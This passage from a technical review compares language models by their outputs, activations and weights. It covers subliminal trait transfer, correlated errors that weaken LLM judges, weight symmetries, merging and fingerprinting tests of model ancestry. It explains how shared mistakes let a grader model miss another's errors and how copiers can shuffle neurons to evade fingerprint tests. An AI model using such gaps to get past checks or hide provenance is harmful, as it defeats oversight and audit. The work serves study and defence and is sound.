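| Data order, but not random start | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The rise is in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. A common start clearly helps in these models but isn't necessary, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. In OLMo models, sharing training data helped slightly more than sharing a start. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

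Skills can pass between models in a similar way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model got better at counting letters after training on the answers that a copy skilled at this task gave to unrelated questions. A Nemotron model did not improve, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control.

The effect is also unreliable. Nief and colleagues passed on a preference for wolves to a student model, which named wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions) was the same as in training. With no system prompt, it named them in 13%, close to the 9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, but Tang and colleagues did produce it when training all the weights.

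Whether two models share an origin is an imperfect guide to how strongly one will influence the other through training. It is still a better guide than the text the first model produces or a rotation-invariant similarity score, neither of which shows how strong that influence will be.

### Using one model to check another

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers. This works badly if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, and the grader also has an error rate of 20%. If their mistakes are independent, the grader will be wrong on about 4 of those 20 questions. If each question has three wrong options, it will choose the same wrong answer as the model on one or two of them and miss those errors. But if the grader is wrong on 15 of the 20 and chooses the same wrong answer on 9, it will miss 9 errors.

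Models tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more if they came from the same company (by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard) or had the same architecture (by about 8). More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

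Comparing shared mistakes with random choice can overstate how similar models are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and might mislead independent models too. But shared mistakes are a problem for a checker whatever their cause. On a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

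Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how this affects grading. Their score, CAPA, compares how often two models choose the same option with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is about 0.28. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so it also accounts for their confidence.

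All nine judges tested gave higher grades to models with a higher CAPA score against them. After controlling for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation between grade and CAPA score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For instance, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%).

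None of these studies tests whether internal similarity predicts shared errors better than comparing answers does. The indirect evidence favours comparing answers. Usama and Chang found higher CKA where models disagreed, and they recommend choosing models for a group by how much their outputs differ. In the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, the internal measure that was best on average at tracking differences in predictions ranked anywhere from first to eighteenth, depending on the models and data. Comparing answers also measures shared mistakes directly and doesn't require access to a model's weights or activations.

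Internal similarity could still help where graded answers are scarce, as with rare failures or questions that nobody can grade. Researchers could test this by measuring how similar models are internally and in their answers on one set of questions, then seeing which measure better predicts shared errors on a very different set. They should use only pairs of models from different families. Until someone does this, the safest way to choose a model to check another's work is to test it on questions with known answers and count how many of the other model's mistakes it misses.

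## How can models be compared by their weights?

Comparing models by their activations or answers gives results that depend on which inputs researchers choose. Weights determine what a model does on every input, so comparing them directly could avoid this dependence. But very different weights can compute the same function. The simplest example is swapping two neurons in the same layer along with their connections, and transformers allow several other changes of this kind.

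### The symmetries of a transformer

A transformer's attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much the head draws on each earlier position, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there. To score an earlier position, the head multiplies the current position's vector x by the query matrix W_Q and the earlier position's vector y by the key matrix W_K. It then takes the dot product of the results:

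score = (xW_Q) · (yW_K) = x (W_Q W_Kᵀ) yᵀ

The score therefore depends only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. If we multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix and W_K by the transpose of its inverse, the two changes cancel. Here is a two-by-two example in which the change of basis is a quarter turn (each bracket is a row):

| | Query matrix | Key matrix | Product W_Q W_Kᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (1, 1) | (1, 3), (0, 1) |
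| After a quarter turn | (−2, 1), (−1, 0) | (0, 1), (−1, 1) | (1, 3), (0, 1) |

If x is (1, 0) and y is (0, 1), the score is 3 in both versions. But the old and new query matrices have a cosine similarity of 0 when treated as lists of four numbers, and so do the old and new key matrices. Someone who compared the matrices one at a time would conclude that the heads had nothing in common.

Many language models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which allows fewer changes to the query and key matrices. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors, two numbers at a time, by angles that depend on position, so that the score can reflect how far apart two tokens are. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, explains that with RoPE, only changes that rotate and rescale each pair of numbers as a whole keep the scores the same at every distance.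 This still allows the quarter turn above but rules out stretching just one number of a pair. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) derives the symmetries of RoPE attention from a more general theory. The value and output matrices have a similar symmetry, which does not depend on how the model encodes position (*Same Function, Different Gradients*, 2026).

Heads can also be swapped within a layer, as neurons can. Rotating the residual stream is different because the same rotation has to be applied to the token table, every layer and the final matrix, according to *ARO* (2026).

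Training can produce weights that differ as much as these symmetries allow. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes three one-layer transformers trained from different random starts to predict the same simple random process. All three were nearly as accurate as possible, but the cosine similarity between their weights was close to zero. Even so, each relied on a three-dimensional part of its activation space, and these parts matched across the models after a change of coordinates.

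Researchers can get around the problem in four main ways: align the two models first, compare only models with a common ancestor, use quantities that symmetries don't change, or compare how the models respond to chosen inputs.

### Matching neurons before subtracting

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) describes a method for reordering one network's neurons to line up with another's. One version of the method pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights. Reordering one layer changes which neurons look similar in the next, so this version works through the layers repeatedly.

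To test a match, researchers blend the two networks by averaging their weights in different proportions. The loss barrier is how far the worst blend's error rises above the average error of the two originals. Without matching, blending can fail even for networks that compute the same function. Averaging the two networks from the neuron-swap example produces a network that outputs 0 for an input of −2, although both originals output 10. Ainsworth and colleagues reduced the barrier to zero for separately trained image networks (ResNets on CIFAR-10), but they also give a counterexample in which reordering the neurons is not enough.

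Matching two transformers takes more than reordering their units. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, match heads by their query-key and value-output products, so each head's arbitrary basis doesn't affect the match. They also fit one rotation for the residual stream with the Procrustes method. They then refine the match by training only the symmetry transformations to reduce the blended model's error on real data.

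Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, developed this further by adjusting both models instead of one. The table shows loss barriers on WikiText for pairs of separately trained Pythia models:

| Method | 160 million weights | 410 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Matching by weights alone | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
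| Learned from text, one model adjusted | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Learned from text, both models adjusted | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Matching by weights alone hardly helped and made the two larger pairs slightly worse. A barrier of 4.75 multiplies perplexity by more than 100, while a barrier of 0.23 multiplies it by about 1.26. The barrier also stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B. Li and Shen suggest that training data, random starts and the training process may matter as well as size.

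The low barriers are good evidence that much of the apparent difference between these models comes from symmetries. However, the successful matches required text, which removes the main advantage of comparing weights. The search directly minimises the blend's error, so a low barrier doesn't mean the aligned weights are nearly equal. The two models must also have compatible architectures, widths and tokenizers.

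### Comparing changes from a shared ancestor

Alignment is much less of a problem when two models come from the same base model. Fine-tuning continues training from existing weights and usually changes them only a little, so neuron 17 in one version still corresponds to neuron 17 in the other. We can subtract the base model's weights from each version's weights and compare the differences. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues call such a difference a task vector.

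Suppose a base model has weights (10, 10, 10), and two fine-tuned versions have (10.1, 10, 10) and (10, 10.1, 10). The cosine similarity between the versions is above 0.9999, because nearly all of each version's weights come from the base. Subtracting the base weights gives the task vectors (0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0, which means the two rounds of training changed the model in unrelated ways.

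In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues used such differences to compare six ways of training one model to reason, all on the same data. Three of the methods, including plain imitation of worked solutions, changed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Filtering or reweighting the bad solutions affected only the size of the change. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, changed the weights in an unrelated direction. It was also the only method that was clearly more accurate, solving 93.5% of GSM8K's maths problems compared with 87% to 88%.

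We can also add several task vectors to a base model to combine skills, but the changes interfere with one another. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with eight image classifiers, each fine-tuned from the same base model for a different task. The model that combined their task vectors kept on average 63.7% of the separate classifiers' accuracy.

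### Quantities that symmetries leave alone

Another approach is to compute something from the weights that has the same value in every equivalent version of a model. The product W_Q W_Kᵀ stays the same under changes of basis inside a head, but not under rotations of the residual stream. A quarter turn of the stream changes the product in the example from (1, 3), (0, 1) to (1, 0), (−3, 1).

The product's singular values, which measure how much it stretches vectors along its main directions, stay the same under both changes. Here they are about 3.30 and 0.30 before and after the turn. The singular values of the query matrix alone are less reliable, because stretching the query matrix and shrinking the key matrix to compensate can change them.

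Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use an even simpler quantity, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values. This equals the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so it takes very little computation. They calculate it for every layer and compare the lists from the two models, stretching the shorter list if one model has fewer layers, so the method works for models of different sizes. The next section explains what the results show about ancestry.

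However, these quantities discard a lot of information. Every rotation matrix has singular values of 1, for example, so two heads can attend to different things and have identical singular values. If the models use the same conventions, a large difference is informative, but a match is much weaker evidence of similarity.

Bento designed a quantity with a more specific meaning. It measures how much a head's scores can depend on the distance between tokens. Let G be the head's query-key product without the RoPE rotation, and let P(Δ) be the change in that product when the tokens are Δ positions apart. Then

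ρ = the average of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G‖² over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on

If ρ is zero, the head's scores don't depend on distance at any of these values, whatever the input. Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaves like an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what came next. In four language models with 135 million to 7 billion weights, heads with a lower ρ tended to behave more like induction heads, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. This makes sense because an induction head has to match content wherever it appears.

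The ten strongest induction heads were among the lowest 7% of heads by ρ in TinyLlama-1.1B, but only among the lowest 30% in Mistral-7B. So ρ can narrow the search for induction heads but can't identify them by itself. Bento notes that ρ measures what a head could do, and a head with a high ρ may still ignore distance on a given input.

### Giving the models chosen inputs

By definition, symmetries don't change a model's outputs, so we can describe a model by its responses to a fixed list of inputs. For the inputs 2 and −2, both versions of the neuron-swap network have the description (12, 10). The inputs don't have to be realistic. To predict a property of a model, researchers can train the inputs to be as informative as possible.

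This makes the comparison depend on inputs again, and it can't detect differences that don't affect the output, such as those between the two networks that drew the same skull. Running many models can also take a lot of compute. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) make this objection to a method by Yu and Wang, which identifies a model's parent from gradients computed on sample inputs. They add that suitable samples are often unavailable.

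### Reading a model's properties from its weights

The methods so far compare two models. Weight-space learning instead trains a predictor on a collection of models whose properties are known. The predictor takes a model's weights as input and might estimate the model's accuracy, how its developers trained it, or what function it computes.

The best-known result concerns very small networks. In 2020, Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 120,000 image classifiers, each with about 5,000 weights, on four datasets with randomly varied training settings. They described each network by simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean and variance, which don't change when the neurons within a layer are reordered. A predictor used these statistics to estimate accuracy on test images with an R² above 0.98.

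Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen also describe work by Gabriel Eilertsen and colleagues, who trained classifiers to recover a network's training settings from its weights. Other researchers have built predictors whose output stays the same when a network's neurons are reordered, so these predictors can use individual weights instead of summary statistics.

These results come from networks far smaller than current language models. A language model with 7 billion weights is about 1.4 million times as large as Unterthiner's classifiers, and nobody can afford to train 120,000 models of that size as examples. The classifiers also varied widely in quality, and separating badly trained networks from good ones is easier than ranking several good ones.

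Many of the language models in public collections are fine-tuned from a few base models. If most models from one base are good at maths, a predictor of maths ability could score well just by recognising the base. A fair test would have to leave every descendant of a base out of training, then test the predictor on those descendants.

Researchers have had some success at larger scale with hand-designed formulas rather than trained predictors. Bento's ρ is one example. Charles Martin and colleagues use another, fitting a curve to the distribution of a matrix's squared singular values and treating the curve's shape as a sign of how well the model is trained. Such formulas can suggest where to look or which models are badly trained, but they are far from a full description of what a language model can do.

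### Do networks share a small weight subspace?

Kaushik and colleagues argue that networks with the same architecture tend to end up in one small region of weight space, largely regardless of their random starting weights or training data. More precisely, they propose that each layer has a "universal subspace", a small set of directions that accounts for most of the variation between models.

Researchers can compare models by taking the same layer from many of them, subtracting the average weights, and looking for the directions in which the weights vary most. They then rebuild a model using only those directions and test whether it still works.

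The rebuilt models often work well. One experiment used 500 LoRA adapters, each adapting Mistral-7B to a different task. Most of the variation among them lay in 16 or fewer directions per layer. On tasks left out of the analysis, rebuilt adapters scored 72.3 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 73.7 for the originals. The score was only 55.8 when the directions came from 50 adapters, so the method needed a large collection to work this well.

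In another experiment, Kaushik and colleagues analysed about 500 vision transformers and rebuilt five others from 16 directions per layer. Rebuilding lowered the five models' accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8%.

Shared ancestry could explain most of these results. All 500 adapters modify the same Mistral model. The 50 Llama models are also fine-tuned, and many of the vision transformers have names starting with "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a widely used base model. Of the 177 GPT-2 models, more than 110 appear to belong to a single series by one user. Models that start from the same weights and change only slightly will be close together whether or not networks generally converge. The paper's theory also fits this case best, because it assumes a common starting point when it links functions to weights. Kaushik and colleagues say that their theory doesn't prove universality.

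The best evidence against this explanation would come from networks trained separately from scratch. Kaushik and colleagues tested nine such ResNet-50 image classifiers. When they rebuilt each of five models using directions from the others, average accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 77.9%.

But this test splits each layer into small filters, mostly 3 by 3 or 1 by 1 pixels, and looks for common directions among those rather than among whole weight matrices. A 3-by-3 filter has only nine numbers, and a 1-by-1 filter has only one, so a single direction can rebuild any 1-by-1 filter exactly. Filters also have fixed axes, unlike a language model's residual stream, because the top left corner is the same position in every network.

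A test with 20 networks that each generate one 3D shape comes closer, because these networks also started from scratch and the analysis used their full matrices. The rebuilt networks still generated the general shapes, but their average error rose from 0.051 to 0.087. The pictured examples also came from an analysis that included the network being rebuilt, which makes the task easier.

Symmetries are another problem for the claim. Rotating a transformer's residual stream can move its weights out of the supposed universal subspace without changing its outputs. McCann found that the rotations between separately trained copies of Pythia-70m look random, so there is little reason to expect their unaligned weights to share a few directions. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with LoRA adapters. An adapter stores its change to a matrix as a product of two smaller matrices, and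 many different pairs give the same product. Their analysis uses the stored pairs, so its result depends on how training divided the change between the two matrices.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for treating weights as data, calls the finding "still preliminary". The results suggest that fine-tuning one model for many tasks changes it along relatively few directions, which is useful for storing and combining adapters, but they are weak evidence that separately trained language models share a weight subspace. To test for a shared subspace, researchers could train many language models from different random starts, align them as Li and Shen do, and check whether directions found in some models can be used to reconstruct the weights of the others.

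### What weights and activations each reveal

The main advantage of comparing weights is that it doesn't require a probe set. Suppose a model behaves differently when a prompt contains a certain rare phrase. A probe set of 1,000 ordinary sentences almost certainly won't include that phrase, but the weights must contain whatever produces the behaviour. Finding it there is still difficult, but comparing the weights with those of the base model could at least show which layers have changed.

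Activations show which parts of a model matter for the inputs that people care about. Two models may differ greatly in weights that hardly affect ordinary text, or only slightly in weights that affect almost every answer. Researchers can also use activations to compare models with different architectures.

Activations are easier to align than weights when models don't share an ancestor. McCann tested this on transformers with only 104,000 weights. Some copies shared fixed input and output matrices, while others were trained entirely separately. A rotation matched the activations in both cases, but the mismatch between the weights was about 14 times larger for the copies that shared nothing. Activations are therefore usually the better choice for comparing separately trained language models. Weights are most useful for comparing models that come from the same base, where even small differences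 can be informative.

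## Can weights show that one model was built from another?

Further training usually changes a model's weights so little that a simple comparison with the original reveals the ancestry. The comparison requires both models' weights, and it is harder if someone has tried to hide the copying. Researchers use the term "fingerprint" for a feature that survives later modification and so reveals a model's origin.

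### Why ancestry leaves a trace

Training begins with random weights. If we fill two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with independent random numbers centred on zero, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/4,096, or 0.0002. Training the two models separately does little to raise this similarity, but a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's because fine-tuning changes them only slightly.

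Models fine-tuned from the same parent also stay close to each other, though not as close as they are to the parent. Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned one vision model three times, changing only the random seed, and each copy was closer to the parent than to the other copies. We should expect this if the three runs changed the weights in unrelated directions, because two perpendicular steps of length 1 from the same point end about 1.4 apart.

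We can treat ancestry as a statistical question. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from separately drawn random weights, even if they share an architecture and training data. A test can err by flagging an independently developed model as a copy or by missing a real copy, and a good fingerprint should make both errors rare.

### A test of independent training

The symmetry that makes weights hard to compare can also be used to calculate the exact probability of a match by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* relies on ordinary training treating all neurons in a layer alike, so a model was equally likely to end up with its neurons in any order. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and we pair each neuron in one model with a different neuron in the other to make the paired weights as similar as possible. If the models are independent, all 24 pairings are equally likely,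 so the chance that every neuron is paired with the one in the same position is 1/24, or about 4%. With thousands of neurons, even a rough match in order is practically impossible by chance.

The full test has three steps:

1. In each layer, pair the two models' neurons by the cosine similarity of their incoming weights or of their activations.
2. Compute the rank correlation between the positions of paired neurons, and convert it into a p-value.
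3. Combine the p-values from all layers into one.

The researchers tested 21 models with the architecture of Llama-7B, which make 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The test identified all 69, with p-values around 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that a standard computer format can hold. Four models unrelated to Llama 2 had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88 when compared with it. Llemma, one of the related models, had trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's training, over a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

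Comparing outputs was less reliable. CodeLlama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in next-token probabilities than two independently trained models did.

The p-values are valid as long as one of the two models had ordinary training, so a developer can test a suspect model without trusting its owner. But a copier can defeat the test by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning. The researchers therefore designed a second test for feed-forward layers with two incoming matrices, whose outputs are multiplied together neuron by neuron. Because of this multiplication, a copier who reorders one matrix has to reorder the other in the same way. The test pairs the two models' neurons twice, once using each matrix's outputs, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

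The second test also works on models with different architectures. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used by Meta to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It still detected a relationship after the researchers replaced single feed-forward layers of a Llama 2 descendant with layers twice as wide that they had trained from scratch.

The test's p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but those of the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. However, for two OLMo models that differed only in their random starts and the order of their data, the p-value fell from 0.81 to 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 as training went on. Independent models could develop matching neurons if they learn similar features, which would lower the p-value even though neither model was built from the other. But the fall may be chance, since there are only four values, and the unrelated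 Llama-type models showed no sign of the problem.

### Fingerprints that undo a disguise

HuRef (Boyi Zeng and colleagues, 2024) multiplies weight matrices together so that rearrangements cancel out, and compares the products by cosine similarity. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef also turns each fingerprint into a picture that people can compare by eye. A cryptographic proof lets others verify the fingerprint.

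HuRef has weaknesses, however. *Independence Tests* describes changes to the weights that evade it, and Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, found that it doesn't survive extensive further training. Their replacement, AWM, works as follows:

1. Take the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies, and compare the two tables that turn tokens into vectors. Find the reordering of axes, with sign flips where needed, that makes the tables most similar.
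2. Apply the same reordering and flips to one model's query and key matrices.
3. Compare the matrices layer by layer with a bias-corrected version of CKA, which ignores rotations within the attention heads, and average the absolute scores.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of language models, and it separated the two groups perfectly. The related models had gone through one of six kinds of modification: fine-tuning on examples, further pretraining on up to 5.5 trillion tokens, reinforcement learning, adding image or other inputs, pruning (removing weights) and upcycling. Upcycling turns a model into a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of several parallel feed-forward blocks. A comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

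A method that wrongly flags none of 90 unrelated pairs could still have a false-positive rate of about 3%, even if the pairs are independent. The size of the gap between the scores of related and unrelated pairs is better evidence. In tests by Chen and colleagues, AWM scored every unrelated pair below 0.01 and every pair with a common base model above 0.99.

### Fingerprints from activations and random seeds

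*REEF* (2024) compares the models' activations instead of their weights. Its score is CKA, so rotating or reordering a copied model's axes doesn't lower the score. But REEF uses only 200 inputs, and with so few, unrelated wide models can get a high CKA by chance. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that unrelated representations can reach 0.976 with 200 inputs and vectors of 8,192 numbers. This matches the formula for random activations given earlier, and it probably helps explain why Zeng and colleagues found that REEF often flags independent models as copies. Bias-corrected CKA removes this high baseline.

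Tong and colleagues, in *SeedPrints* (2026), look for traces of a model's random starting weights. An untrained transformer already favours some tokens over others, depending on its random seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a test that uses these preferences. Researchers run both models on the same inputs, average each model's output vectors, find the entries with the highest averages, and test statistically whether the preferences match. Tong and colleagues report that the preferences persist through pretraining and fine-tuning in Llama-style and Qwen-style models. Their method can identify a model even early in pretraining, when they found that older fingerprinting methods fail.

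This directly addresses the null hypothesis, because two models are independent when they have separate random starts. Rotating the weights also can't hide the preferences if the comparison uses logits.

### A common base or just a common maker?

Chen and colleagues compared several weight fingerprints in August 2026, including their own, Trace. As described earlier, Trace summarises each layer by the overall size of its weights. The similarity score is the correlation between two models' lists of layer sizes, averaged over the different kinds of matrix. They also tested a method by Do-hyeon Yoon and colleagues that correlates how widely the attention weights are spread in each layer. The table gives the lowest and highest score in each group:

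| Method | 27 unrelated pairs | 10 pairs from the same series | 20 pairs with a common base |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 0.0003 to 0.008 | 0.0007 to 0.67 | 0.997 to 1 |
| HuRef | −0.10 to 0.38 | does not apply | 0.996 to 1 |
| Spread of attention weights | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.57 to 0.99 | 0.997 to 1 |
| Trace | 0.03 to 0.62 | 0.45 to 0.93 | 0.997 to 1 |

(Chen and colleagues count more than 110 pairs, but half are copies of these with slight noise added.)

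All four methods separate models with a common base from the rest, although the margin is small for the method that compares the spread of attention weights. On that measure, two unrelated models, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, had a correlation of 0.96, so a correlation of 0.95 is not strong evidence of copying.

AWM can't reliably tell models of the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, from unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues see this as a failure, but that depends on the question. If a company trains a small and a large model separately, neither is built from the other, so a score near zero is correct when the question is about descent.

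Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same company, have the highest AWM score in the middle group, 0.67. No other pair in that group scored above 0.09. We would expect this if Mistral had made Mixtral by upcycling Mistral-7B, in which case the pair belongs with the models that share a base.

Trace seems to detect similar training recipes as well as shared weights. This helps in guessing who made a model, but a moderate score is not evidence of copying. Moderate scores can also be sensitive to small changes in the weights. Adding tiny random noise to the weights of Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B reduced their Trace score from 0.62 to 0.03, while scores for models with a common base hardly changed.

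Chen and colleagues use a second measure, subspace alignment, to estimate how far a descendant has moved from its base. It compares the main directions in which two models' matrices stretch vectors, and the score is how well the worst-matching directions agree. The score was 0.976 when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of a set of 52,000 instructions, and 0.889 when they used the whole set. Qwen3-4B and its official instruction-trained version scored only 0.208, which suggests much heavier training. But storing Qwen2.5-7B's weights with only 4 bits each reduced the score to 0.357 without further training, so a low score doesn't show what kind of change someone made.

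### From pairs to a family tree

None of these similarity scores shows which model came first. A high score between two models could mean that the first is the parent, that the second is, or that both descend from a third. Model Tree Heritage Recovery, a method from Horwitz and colleagues, is meant to find both the links and their direction across a collection of models.

The method links models by the distance between their weights. In a family of 21 models, the distance between two models correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between them in the tree. For models with LoRA adapters, the method uses the rank of the difference between two models' weights, which is the number of independent directions in that difference. A rank-8 adapter changes each matrix along at most 8 directions, but two siblings with adapters of rank 8 and 16 can differ along 24.

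Kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers, can indicate which of two related models is the parent. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average second power. The weights −1, −1, 1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while six zeros with one −1 and one 1 have a kurtosis of 4. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises almost steadily during pretraining and falls during fine-tuning, so a parent should have a higher kurtosis than a model fine-tuned from it. They suggest that this is because broad data requires more varied weights than a narrow task does.

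Suppose three fine-tuned models X, Y and Z have kurtosis 5.0, 4.6 and 4.3. The distance is 1 between X and Y, 1.2 between Y and Z, and 1.6 between X and Z. The method scores each possible link by its distance, plus a penalty of, say, 0.4 if the proposed parent has the lower kurtosis. The chain X → Y → Z totals 1 + 1.2 = 2.2. Reversing it gives 3.0, and making X the parent of both Y and Z gives 2.6, so the method chooses the original chain, which has the lowest total. For larger collections, it first sorts the models into separate families and then uses a standard algorithm to find the tree with the lowest total in each.

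The researchers tested the method on collections of 105 vision transformers in five families, and counted a link as correct only if its direction was right. Accuracy was 100% for LoRA adapters of varying rank, 96% for adapters of the same rank and 94% for full fine-tuning. When a collection mixed LoRA and full fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 83%. Random guessing would give about 5%. For five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the method found every link but one.

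These are good results, but they come almost entirely from vision models and image generators. The method also requires knowing whether each model went through general training or specialised fine-tuning, because kurtosis moves in opposite directions in the two cases. The tests also supplied the number of families. A poorly documented public collection may not provide this information.

### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

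In January 2026, a similarity score interpreted without a baseline led to a dispute in South Korea. Upstage had entered its language model Solar Open 100B in a government programme for domestic AI. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of rival Sionic AI, claimed that the model might be a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reported that Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalisation weights. The claim mattered because the science ministry's rules required random starting weights and a full training record, and banned any reuse of pretrained weights.

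Normalisation weights are learned numbers that a model multiplies an activation vector by after rescaling it. They usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so their cosine similarity is high for almost any two models. For example, the lists (0.9, 1, 1.1, 1) and (1.1, 1, 0.9, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one is high exactly where the other is low. If we subtract each list's average first, the cosine similarity becomes the Pearson correlation, which is −1 here.

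Sionic AI later made this correction itself and withdrew the argument. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compares the two models with INTELLECT-3, which is openly a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and with Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE. These are the results for the layer where each pair had the highest cosine similarity:

| Models | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
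| Solar and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Published similarity figures for Solar and GLM differ. Sionic AI gives 0.99 for its original claim, while KoreaTechDesk gives 96.8% for the same claim. Sionic AI's new calculation gives 0.94 to 0.99 depending on the layer, with an average of 0.95. None of these figures is evidence of copying, because Phi scores just as high. Mismatched layers of Solar and GLM were also nearly as similar (0.94 on average) as layers at the same depth.

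The correction removes the evidence for copying, but it doesn't prove that Upstage trained Solar independently. If someone had copied GLM and reordered the axes of its residual stream, the normalisation weights would have been reordered too, and the correlation would also be close to zero. Sionic AI acknowledges that normalisation weights alone can't establish whether Solar was copied, and recommends applying HuRef and REEF. AWM or the second independence test would be better choices, because REEF gives false alarms and HuRef has weaknesses.

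Upstage's best evidence was its training record. At a public session in Seoul on 2 January, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and copies of the model saved at different stages. The model's error started high and fell gradually, as it does when training starts from random weights. Such a record is more informative than a comparison of normalisation weights, if inspectors can check that the saved copies are genuine. The ministry announced a further round of verification before its evaluation in mid-January.

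KoreaTechDesk reported another of Upstage's figures, that only 0.0004% of Solar's parameters matched GLM's. This figure is less helpful because it probably describes how much of the model Ko compared, not how much of it matched. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 48 layers, activation vectors of 4,096 numbers and 102.6 billion weights. Two sets of normalisation weights per layer would come to about 393,000 numbers, or 0.0004% of the model.

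The two models have similar designs. Upstage kept Solar's arrangement of experts close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and trained the model on about 20 trillion tokens. Copying a published design is common and doesn't involve copying any weights.

A 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu model also depended on a summary statistic. Yoon and colleagues compared the spread of attention weights in Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen and argued that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen, which Huawei denied. The spread is a better fingerprint than the cosine similarity of normalisation weights because it hardly changes during further training. But Zeng and colleagues warn that using it risks false accusations, and later tests by Chen and colleagues support this warning, since six of the 27 unrelated pairs had correlations above 0.9. A high correlation is a reason to examine the weights more closely,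 for example by matching neurons, but is not enough to establish copying.

### What weight tests miss

Distillation can pass on much of a model's ability without copying any of its weights. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, and it can start from random weights or from a third model's weights. *Independence Tests* therefore counts a teacher and a separately initialised student as independent. That is correct for weights, but a developer or regulator may instead want to know whether the student was distilled from the teacher.

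Chen and colleagues report a Trace score of 0.999 under "distillation" for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, so the score shows that the student's weights came from Qwen, but not that weight tests can detect a teacher. Finding the teacher requires evidence from the models' outputs.

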